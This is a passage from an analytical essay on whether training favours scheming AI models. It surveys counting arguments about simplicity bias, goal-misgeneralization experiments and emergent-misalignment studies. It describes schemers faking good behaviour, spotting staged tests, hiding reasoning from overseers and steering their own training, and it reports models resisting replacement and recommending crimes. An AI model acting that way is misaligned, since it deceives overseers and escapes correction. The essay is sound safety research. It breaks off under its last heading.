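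A critic of Carlsmith's report argued that m is large, using the example of an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws the picture the user requested. Such networks are rarer than ones that go straight to the picture, because drawing any llama takes particular parameter values, whereas a network that doesn't draw one can have almost any values in those layers. A crude count suggests the opposite because it includes many possible llamas but only one direct network. The critic thought schemers were also rarer, because they have to form a goal and reason from it to the value of good performance before starting on the task.

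Hubinger replied that a llama contributes nothing to the final picture, while a schemer's goal may be an efficient way to get the model to work out how to do well. A non-schemer that aims at high scores might have to memorize facts about training that a schemer can derive. The critic had expected this answer and said that circuits that derive facts also take up parameters. In the calculation, the critic is raising m and Hubinger is raising a. Neither offered a measurement, although every bit doubles or halves the odds.

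In his talk, Hubinger says he expects training to favour schemers by default but doesn't know by how many bits. He thinks developers might close a 10-bit gap with a change as modest as training several models and combining their answers, but might have to redesign training completely to close a 10,000-bit gap. He would be surprised by a gap of only one or two bits in either direction.

### Pointing at what the model already knows

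Hubinger's case is strongest if an aligned model has to store a complicated account of what people want. Developers now usually begin by pretraining a model to predict large amounts of text, which also teaches it a good deal about instructions, honesty and human preferences. Making these its goals may then require only a short pointer to what it has already learned.

Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, argued that a schemer must have such a pointer, because to do well in training it has to represent what training rewards and be able to refer to it in its plans. An aligned model with the same knowledge could use the same pointer as its goal, so *a* would be the length of the pointer, not of everything it refers to. In the worked example, cutting *a* from 18 bits to 12 reduces the schemers' advantage from 256:1 to 4:1, and cutting it to 10 eliminates the advantage.

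Another reader, in the thread on Belrose and Pope, objected to measuring a goal's complexity in the outside world. By that measure, scheming would become less likely if developers collected their training text by a simple rule, such as taking every page linked from a Reddit post with more than three upvotes, instead of by the complicated procedures they actually use. The reader found this very implausible. The relevant measure is how complex a goal is for a model that already knows a lot about the world, and by that measure a close stand-in for reward may be as simple as any other goal.

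Hubinger thinks a good pointer is harder to specify than it sounds. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by people will follow a person. Similarly, a model might learn to follow the instructions in a certain computer file, or those of the head of the company, and either will lead to errors in some situation. He assumes that developers will test so many situations that every error eventually lowers the model's score. A schemer avoids these errors because it adjusts its behavior as soon as it learns what the trainers are looking for.

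This is a problem for anyone who wants a perfectly aligned model, but less of a problem for the claim that training avoids schemers. A model with a slightly wrong pointer has misgeneralized its goal, but it is still not a schemer. How much the error counts against the model depends on how often training exposes the error. Modern models also learn about their users' intentions from a vast range of text, so they are less likely than a duckling to settle on the first thing they see.

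Carlsmith tried to estimate how many extra parameters a more complicated goal would require, starting with the number needed to store a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. That is at most ten billion parameters, or about a million per concept. Even if a schemer could do without the concept of honesty altogether, it would save only about a millionth of the model's parameters.

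A schemer also needs a concept of honesty, since it has to understand honesty to fake it. Any remaining difference in simplicity therefore lies in the pointers, the parameters that make a concept the model's goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. *Wabi-sabi* may take more parameters to understand, but it is unclear why someone who understands both would need more parameters to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

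Carlsmith then imagines that the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list and specifies a goal by its number. Low numbers might take fewer bits to write, and a schemer could use whichever suitable goal had the lowest number. Suppose the list has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Each can have its own 50-bit label, so an efficient encoding needs at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest non-scheming goal has a label of average length and each bit takes one parameter, a schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith calls this an intuition pump and expects the details to be tricky.

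With Hubinger's coin flips, each extra bit halves a goal's probability, so a goal that takes 50 more bits is about a quadrillion times less probable, even though 50 bits is tiny compared with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD picks models in proportion to their simplicity. The explanation he finds most convincing for why SGD would favour simpler models is that a model which saves parameters in one place can use them to score better elsewhere, and 50 spare parameters would hardly improve anything. So small a saving would matter only if SGD favoured short descriptions for their own sake.

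There is some evidence that networks prefer simpler functions. Mingard and colleagues found that tiny networks with small starting weights were about half as likely to compute a function for each extra bit of its complexity. But they measured this for whole functions of seven inputs. Without a similar measurement for a large language model's goals, Carlsmith's 50 bits could have almost no effect on which goals the model learns, or could almost entirely determine them.

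### What a strong preference for simple goals would predict

If SGD heavily penalized each additional bit of complexity, it ought to produce schemers with extremely simple goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal available, the model should end up with that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of this, and notes that people who worry about schemers usually imagine goals closer to the training task, such as wanting gold over all of time. Prominence in training might make a goal simpler to pursue, but this would make non-scheming goals simpler too, since few things are more prominent in training than the task and the reward.

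A strong pressure toward simplicity would also weaken one of the usual motives for scheming. In the standard account, a schemer performs well so that training won't change its goal. If SGD keeps simplifying the model's goal however well it performs, a model that understands this has less reason to perform well. Hubinger suggested in discussion that it might still do so, on the chance that its goal is the one SGD favours. Carlsmith doubted that a model would think this if it could tell that a simpler goal was available.

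A bias toward simplicity may help networks generalize because the patterns in real data tend to be simple. A network that prefers the simpler account of how objects fall, for example, will often be right. This explanation doesn't extend to goals because, as Carlsmith points out in a footnote, no fact in the world makes one final goal correct (unless there are objective moral truths). The bias may still influence a model's goals, but the lack of a similar explanation is a problem for Hubinger as much as for the critics who hope that simplicity will favour honest models.

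Belrose and Pope answered the simplicity argument with another parody. In the parody, a network that overfits could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same output, whereas one that generalizes has to do something complicated, so overfitting should be simpler and SGD should prefer it. Carlsmith replied that matching the training data and then switching to an unrelated function doesn't seem simple. The network would need the complicated behaviour, the constant output and a way of telling when to switch. His reply works against the parody, but a critic could use it against schemers by arguing that they also need a way of telling when to switch, which would be part of m in Hubinger's calculation.

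### The cost of extra reasoning

Hubinger and Carlsmith agree that schemers have to do more thinking than non-schemers. Any schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act, knowing that developers may be setting traps. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly try to trick people into breaking the law. A schemer that also sabotages its work has to avoid leaving evidence and keep its excuses consistent with each other and with the known facts, while a model with nothing to hide can simply report what it did.

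Carlsmith roughly compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. Suppose a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer uses ten of them, or 0.1 percent of its computation, to decide to perform well. By his more generous estimate, a simpler goal saves a millionth of its parameters, or 0.0001 percent, so the share of computation lost is a thousand times the share of parameters saved. If the simpler goal saves only 50 parameters, his other estimate, the ratio is 20 million.

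Percentages of two different things don't show which matters more to SGD, and Carlsmith calls the comparison initial and hazy. A network can do many things at once, so the extra steps might not delay the task at all. A model with a memory could also decide once to play along and store that conclusion, which would take up some space but avoid repeating the reasoning for every input.

In his talk, Hubinger accepts that speed counts against schemers but doubts that training will favour speed for long. Developers build larger models because these can do more computation. He argues that a strong preference for the least computation makes models generalize badly, so developers will move away from it. As evidence, he cites experiments on double descent, a pattern in which performance on new data gets worse and then better as a network grows. In a translation task, the networks that generalized worst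 were about the smallest that could fit the training data.

Hubinger treats the number of parameters in the whole network as a measure of computation, whereas Carlsmith treats the number an algorithm uses as a measure of simplicity. A small network is short of both time and space, so the experiments don't show which shortage made it generalize badly. They also don't rule out a mild preference for speed among large networks. Carlsmith thinks a mild preference might be enough if the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is much larger than the advantage of the simpler goal.

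Developers could also reward a model for keeping its written reasoning short. Hubinger thought this might make the model honest on easy problems, where thinking about a takeover would be wasted effort. On hard problems the model has to reason at length, so a little scheming would lengthen its reasoning by a smaller proportion. Byrnes also accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the false story. But he suspects this may be only infinitesimal evidence against scheming.

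### Slow changes and short chains of reasoning

Belrose and Pope argue that a bias toward slowly changing functions disfavours schemers, which must change their behaviour dramatically when they detect a subtle sign that they could escape. But honest models also have to react sharply to small cues. If a user asks a model to delete a file, adding the word "not" should reverse what it does. One missing character can decide whether a program runs, and one wrong digit should make a model reject a password. Useful models have learned to handle all of these cases, so the bias can't prevent sharp changes in general.

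A critic could still object that training rewards a model for noticing the word "not", which can outweigh a preference for slow change, but doesn't reward it for betraying its developers, so no such reward offsets the preference when the model switches to betrayal. This counts against a schemer with a special switch for betrayal, but less against one that relies on its ordinary planning, since training has already taught it to change course when a small detail changes what is possible. The type of network also matters, since Teney and colleagues found that multiplying internal signals together, as language models do, pushes networks toward more complex functions.

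The other argument concerns depth. Residual connections create many short routes through many modern deep networks. Belrose and Pope describe such networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and think that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning that shallow networks would struggle to carry out.

The critic who used the llama example gave a reason why even a deep network might prefer short chains. Suppose a task takes six operations, and a network has 12 layers in which to place them. If each operation needs the result of the one before, there are 924 ways to assign the operations to layers. If they instead form two independent chains of three that can share layers, each chain has 220 possible placements, which makes 220 × 220 = 48,400 combinations. If every placement is equally likely, the parallel solution is about 52 times as probable as the sequential one.

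This would make long reasoning within a single pass through the network less likely. But a language model makes one pass for every word or piece of a word it writes, and each pass can use what it has already written. A model that reasons in writing can therefore take many more steps than it has layers. Critics have replied that overseers could then read the scheming, unless the model had learned to disguise it. So a schemer would have to either limit its reasoning to the few steps that one pass allows or write it where overseers could read it.

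How much protection this gives depends on how much a model can work out silently, and the critic expected that to be very little. In earlier experiments, models trained on "A is B" statements often failed to infer that "B is A". The critic argued that a model that couldn't make this inference silently was unlikely to deduce from an arbitrary goal exactly what its trainers wanted. The critic expected later models to do better, but added that their silent reasoning might still lag far behind their open reasoning. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence from current models.

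### Abilities that a powerful model already has

Some of these arguments are about whether a network can scheme at all. Byrnes agrees that planning and deceiving are complicated. A network with random parameters can't do either, GPT-2 couldn't, and counting arguments correctly imply that most networks can't. But people who ask whether a powerful AI would scheme already assume that it can plan and deceive. If it can, training has overcome whatever made those abilities unlikely, so their complexity no longer counts against scheming.

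This also answers one of Belrose and Pope's comparisons. They write that the part of the brain that handles language doesn't secretly pretend to do so in pursuit of a hidden goal. But that part can't make long-term plans on its own, unlike a whole person, and some people do scheme.

Byrnes's point removes only part of the difference in Hubinger's calculation. Both kinds of model have a planner, so the complexity of building one no longer counts against scheming. But a scheming model still has to connect that planner to a hidden goal and use computation to keep checking for opportunities to pursue it. Byrnes's point also doesn't settle whether the model has a long-term goal of its own. Kirk doubted that SGD could easily stretch a short-term goal into a long-term one. For instance, a model might have learned to start wrapping up its work near the end of a task, and it is hard to see what pursuing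 that forever would mean.

The order in which abilities and goals develop could also matter. Kirk suggested that a model might acquire an aligned goal before it could plan far enough ahead to scheme. Hubinger allows for this in his talk, but considers it less likely than the path to scheming. If a model's goal already matches what training rewards by the time it understands training, becoming a schemer would not improve its score, so SGD would not push it toward scheming. Hubinger's bit-counting covers a different case, in which training produces the same kind of model whatever path it takes.

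The table sets out which kind of model each measure favours, and what has to be true for it to do so.

| Measure of simplicity | Model it favours | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one goal's description | Non-schemer in the worked example, 18 bits to 25 | The simplest aligned goal is shorter than any scheming goal |
| Total probability of all goals of each kind | Schemer in the worked example, 256 to 1 | Goals are separate, all long-term goals train equally well, and scheming needs no extra machinery |
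| Parameters needed to point at a goal | Schemer, by at most about 50 in a trillion | The model already understands what its users want |
| Computation for each answer | Non-schemer | The extra reasoning takes resources away from the task |
| Slow change as the input changes | Non-schemer | Betrayal needs a switch of its own, separate from ordinary planning |
| Short chains of reasoning | Non-schemer | The model can't do enough reasoning silently |

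## Experiments in which several goals fit the same training data

Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify a real model's goal, but researchers can study the bias without that measurement. They train networks on data that two goals fit equally well, then test them in situations where the goals require different actions. The training data doesn't favor either goal, so if separately trained networks keep following the same one, their inductive bias must be the reason.

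### Running right or reaching the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and tries to collect a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward, so an agent that ran right would score the same as one that looked for coins.

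The team then tested the agents on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The result was the same when the team trained from different random starts. Further tests suggested that the agents had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can overstate how often it is pursuing the coin. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

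These agents played well on levels they had never seen, so they had not overfitted in the usual sense. The same training gave them both a general skill and the wrong goal. This supports premise 2, because the inductive bias determined which of two goals they pursued.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. These results give some support to critics of the counting argument. Even with a few random coins, a vast number of strange rules would fit every training level, such as going for the coin only in levels that resemble those few. But the agents learned the intended rule, presumably because it is simpler.

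A similar change worked less well in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

In another game, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agents had learned to pursue a means to the reward for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents can learn such proxy goals because they give more frequent feedback, as well as because they are simpler, so simplicity is probably not the only bias involved.

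The fix also requires training levels in which the two goals lead to different scores. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to find such levels automatically, but it assumes that developers can train on them and that the reward in them is correct. To distinguish a schemer from an honest model, the equivalent of moving the coin would be giving the model a real chance to seize power. Developers can stage a fake chance, but a schemer that recognizes it as fake will behave well and earn the same reward as the honest model.

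### The simplest feature

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in colour but not in shape, 89 percent of the time.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of choice on a much larger scale and found the opposite preference, with shape usually mattering more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some with one target and others with a second target afterwards. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, with 100 attempts at each pairing. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. Both teams trained agents on pictures of mazes, so which feature is easiest for a network to learn evidently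 depends on details that people wouldn't consider part of the goal.

The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent, much as chess players are rated, and the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the pairings left out of the calculation. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects.

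The order of training also mattered, and swapping it could change the final preferences considerably. Agents kept some preference for features of their first target after training on a second one. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second target. Kirk's suggestion that a model might acquire an aligned goal before it can scheme depends on early goals lasting in this way. Early goals did last in these small agents, but a bad goal learned early would have the same advantage.

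*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured how strongly neural networks prefer simple features. In one of its datasets, each picture consisted of a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck, so either half was enough to tell them apart. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits among the test pictures, and the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled the photographs instead, the networks did as well as before, which showed that they relied only on the digit.

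In an artificial dataset, a single straight cut through one feature could classify 95 percent of examples correctly, while each of the other features allowed perfect accuracy but required four cuts. The networks still relied on the simpler, less accurate feature. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did not reliably help.

Shah and colleagues point out that earlier work had credited simplicity bias only with preventing overfitting. In their experiments, the same bias made networks fragile and sometimes less accurate. Researchers had kept the bias because it helped on one kind of test, and it also had effects that the test did not measure, as the transfer claim requires, but those effects were bad. Teney and colleagues later showed that changing a network's units could shift its reliance from the digit to the photograph, so the preference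 also depends on the network's design.

A larger dataset can overcome the preference. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe a network as if it were choosing the rule p that gives the shortest total description of the rule and the training labels:

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly.

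Suppose that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut uses fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, after which the intended rule uses fewer. A third rule that memorizes quirks of the training set might take 11,100 bits and waste nothing, and it would use the fewest after 100,000 examples. More data therefore helps at first, by favouring the intended rule, but eventually hurts, by favouring memorization. Marty and colleagues built a set of digit images with a misleading colour and a complicated watermark, and their networks moved between features in the order the formula predicts.

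The formula also shows why more data of the same kind would not separate an honest model from a schemer. If both fit the training data equally well, D(p) is the same for both, and increasing N adds the same amount to each model's total. The totals then differ only in L(p), the complexity of the model.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models give a more worrying example of training data that fit more than one disposition. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI chat model, by training it further on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

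*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions in that experiment were misaligned, but only 6 percent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. So the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

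Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Betley and colleagues have since described a related effect called weird generalization, which Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data that generalizes to broader behaviour.

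*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same thing with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. The broad misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so loss of safety training does not fully explain it.

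Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding models for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so they took this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" for a model, perhaps because the model already represents it.

To measure these percentages, researchers usually have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that using a different judge or different cut-offs can substantially change the rate for the same answers.

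### Why the broad solution wins

The bad advice in these experiments fits at least two dispositions. A model could give bad advice only about medicine, or it could be malicious in general. Anna Soligo and Edward Turner (not the Alex Turner who argued with Hubinger) investigated why training leads to the general disposition. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they describe forcing a model to learn the narrow one and comparing the two.

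Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. The general misalignment disappeared only when Soligo and Turner reduced the bad advice to one in twelve examples, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

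A direct penalty on any change outside medicine worked. During training, the researchers compared the model's predictions on other subjects with those of the original chat model and penalized the difference. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore express the narrow solution, but training did not find it without the penalty.

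They obtained a narrow and a broad solution in each of three forms. One was a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The others were adapters of two sizes, which are small sets of new parameters that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed. They then made three comparisons:

- **Size of the change.** They scaled each solution up and down and measured its error on the bad medical advice. The broad solution reached a lower error than the narrow one, and typically did so with a smaller parameter norm, which is the overall size of the change to the model.
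- **Robustness to noise.** They mixed each solution x with random noise y at right angles to it, using the formula √(1 − ε²)x + εy. At ε = 0.6, for example, the result contains 0.8 of the original and 0.6 of the noise. The narrow solution's error rose faster in all three forms.
- **Stability.** They removed the penalty from a model that had learned the narrow solution and kept training. It went back to being broadly misaligned.

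A reader asked why a cartoonishly evil model would have lower error when giving bad medical advice than a normal model that makes an exception for medicine. One reply was that the narrow model has to recognize medical questions and incurs a large loss when it misses one. Suppose a broad model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.9, while a narrow model gives it 0.99 on the 95 percent of questions it recognizes and 0.01 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, about 0.94, but training penalizes the negative logarithm of the probability, which averages 0.24 for the narrow model and 0.11 for the broad one.

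The reader doubted that a good language model would often fail to recognize a medical question, and suggested that training might just produce a good version of simpler behaviour sooner. The respondent did not claim to have shown that missed questions were the cause, and the experiments did not test whether they were.

The broad solution's lower error also makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about inductive bias, because the two solutions did not fit the data equally well. But the broad solution fitted better with a smaller change to the model. This resembles the mechanism Carlsmith found most convincing, in which a model that uses fewer resources for one thing can score better overall.

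Zhang and colleagues looked for a less misaligned solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training, and found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower training error. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model learned the bad advice more thoroughly.

However, the broad solution does not always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations. Only one became noticeably misaligned in general, at 18 percent. The source of the bad examples may also matter. Another reader of Soligo and Turner's post noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so the instruction itself might be the easiest thing to learn from the data.

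Results from training on human-written data are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum and found broad misalignment, more with the least popular answers than with the most popular. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

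### Characters in the model

General malice is easy for language models to express, probably because their training text includes many malicious characters. Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They found that ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled misalignment, and they named the most influential one the toxic persona. Adding it to the ordinary model's activity made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

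In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

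Nadaf looked for such a structure before any bad training. He gave a model the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answer's wording was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected the model's representation of the speaker. The differences for four unrelated subjects, one of them programming, were far more similar than chance would predict.

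When Nadaf removed this shared part of the activity throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random part with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the shared part to a model with no bad training raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4 percent. This is fairly direct evidence for premise 2 in language models, because fine-tuning on one subject acted through activity that affects the model's behavior on all subjects.

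In this experiment, removing the shared part also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result does not show that Nadaf separated general malice from the ability to give bad advice. He also tested only one model. When he trained that model on insecure code, the version with an educational purpose produced at least as much misalignment as the version without one (4.5 to 8.0 percent against 1.8 to 5.2 percent), contrary to the original result.

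Nadaf also tested an explanation based on volume, like the one for why ordinary training misses poisoned networks. On this explanation, the persona is easy to reach because the model's existing behaviour barely depends on the parameters that control it, so training can change them freely. He found no such flat directions, and behaviour was about seven times more sensitive to changes along the persona directions than along random ones. This counts against the volume explanation, but it doesn't contradict Soligo and Turner, who measured how well a finished solution tolerates noise.

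Other researchers think a change of character explains only part of the broad effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models also get worse at keeping characters apart and give less stable answers when they play the same character repeatedly. If so, some of the effect is damage rather than a new disposition, which makes it weaker evidence about which goals a bias favours.

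### What pretraining makes simple

If a model's pretraining data makes general malice easy for it to express, then changing that data should change which disposition later training produces. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with an invented language so that they could control all of the model's training data. Every task had two acceptable answers, and they labelled one aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was better in itself. They pretrained a small model on both kinds of answer, trained it to prefer the aligned ones, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject.

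On the hardest task, the spread of misaligned answers to other subjects grew from about 7 percent to 15 percent as their share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5 to 100 percent. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15 and 18 percent regardless of that share. The same fine-tuning can therefore generalize differently in models with different pretraining data, though the pretraining data does not always matter.

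Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did something similar with English text. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked each to choose, as an AI assistant, between two actions in situations where misbehaving would help it survive or gain power. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31 percent. Instead adding invented documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1 percent of the text, lowered it to 9 percent.

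The added documents covered situations like those in the questions, so the model might have learned specific answers. But the rate also fell on questions with no matching documents, from 40 to 6 percent. Bad examples had a much weaker effect. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate only to 51 percent on questions with matching documents and left it unchanged on the others. After both models were trained further to be helpful and safe, and were prompted to be so, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model.

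These are only answers to multiple-choice questions, which a schemer could also get right. But they show that a small amount of text can change what a model expects an AI assistant to do, and that later training doesn't erase the change.

The closest language-model equivalent of the coin experiment is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained two copies of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations expressing the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothing, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The effect was weaker in copies trained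 on the documents without the cheese conversations.

Each value became the easier explanation for the cheese preferences in a model already trained on text about it, so neither is simpler in itself. A developer could use this effect to favour good motives, as Li and colleagues did. They trained two models on documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own survival, then on examples of good behaviour. In tests where an AI email assistant discovers that its company may replace it, harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. But this dependence on earlier training also means that nobody can tell which goal a simplicity bias will favour in a language model without knowing what the model has already learned.

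### From general dispositions to schemers

Together, these experiments strongly support premise 2. In CoinRun, training favoured some goals over others that earned the same reward, and in language models it favoured general dispositions over narrow habits. The experiments give much weaker support to premise 3, because the same preference for general solutions that might produce broad decency from good examples produced broad malice from bad ones just as readily.

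How general a trained behavior is can depend on whether the subject or the task changes. Askin and colleagues trained language models on bad answers in three subjects and four kinds of task, and found that misalignment spread easily from medicine to finance or sport but less easily from one task to another. When tutoring, for instance, a model trained to tutor badly was much more misaligned than one trained to give bad critiques. This pattern of generalization didn't match the categories in the researchers' labels.

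A critic of the counting argument could still argue from the failure of the narrow solution that if training avoids an exception for medical questions, it might also avoid one for chances to take power. Like the other arguments about exceptions, this one counts more against a schemer with a separate switch for betrayal than against one whose betrayal follows from its goal.

A reader of Soligo and Turner's post raised a version of this problem. In the reader's experience, changing a model's personality takes less data than teaching it an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password. But some personalities are conditional by nature. A model that had learned to play the training game might, because of that single trait, cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones. It is unknown whether training would instill such a trait as easily as open malice, because the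 trait was not a way to score well in any of these experiments.

The bad examples openly rewarded bad behaviour, so a misaligned model had no reason to hide its misalignment. Even so, good answers can conceal a broader change. With a weaker penalty, some of Soligo and Turner's models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. The penalty had suppressed the disposition without removing it. Nothing suggests that these models were pretending, but testing only their answers would have missed the remaining disposition.

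The misaligned models were also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to realign a model that had been trained on insecure code, and Askin and colleagues found that good examples of almost any task on almost any subject worked. The examples worked because the models were giving bad answers that training could correct, whereas a schemer would not give such answers.

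## How reinforcement learning changes which goals are favoured

Most of the evidence that networks avoid overfitting comes from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for every training example. Language model developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. Worries about scheming mostly concern this later stage, where models learn to carry out long tasks and where thinking about the grader can raise the score. For the transfer claim to hold, the evidence must therefore carry over from supervised learning to RL, as well as from functions to goals.

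### Learning from its own attempts

In supervised learning, the data stay the same whatever the model does. If a network gets an addition problem wrong, the dataset contains the right answer, and training moves the network towards it. In RL, the model produces its own data. The grader scores only what the model tries, and training makes the better attempts more likely, together with whatever reasoning came before them. Training can't directly strengthen a good strategy that the model never tries.

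The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the starting model already does. If it uses a strategy in one attempt out of 10,000, a batch of 1,000 attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of containing that strategy. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an early phase of RL in which models overwhelmingly sample words they have already explored instead of the best ones. Models' outputs can also become less varied during training, which can make further training useless or harmful.

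*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point to motives. The paper uses the term for high-level features inside the model that influence its choice of words, and does not mean feelings. A model might give the same correct answer out of care for the user or out of a wish to please the grader. Reward can strengthen whichever motive was active when the model answered, while inactive motives are never evaluated.

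Much of the simplicity account still applies to RL, because RL adjusts the same kind of network by gradient descent. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the likelihood of many others, and the network's inductive bias influences which ones. The CoinRun agents learned by RL, and their inductive bias determined which of two equally rewarded goals they learned. The survey also cites work in which a very small part of the parameter changes accounted for almost all of a model's improvement in reasoning. That fits the idea that RL adjusts a few broad dispositions more than thousands of separate habits, although it doesn't show that any of those dispositions is a goal.

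The bound on P(f) applies less well to RL, because it describes networks with random parameters, while RL starts from a model that already has strong tendencies. How often that model already behaves in a given way matters instead. More RL training also doesn't reliably rule out wrong rules, because it provides no evidence about situations the model avoids. A schemer could even influence its own training by choosing what to attempt, which it could not do if it were trained on a fixed set of examples.

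### How reward selects a trait

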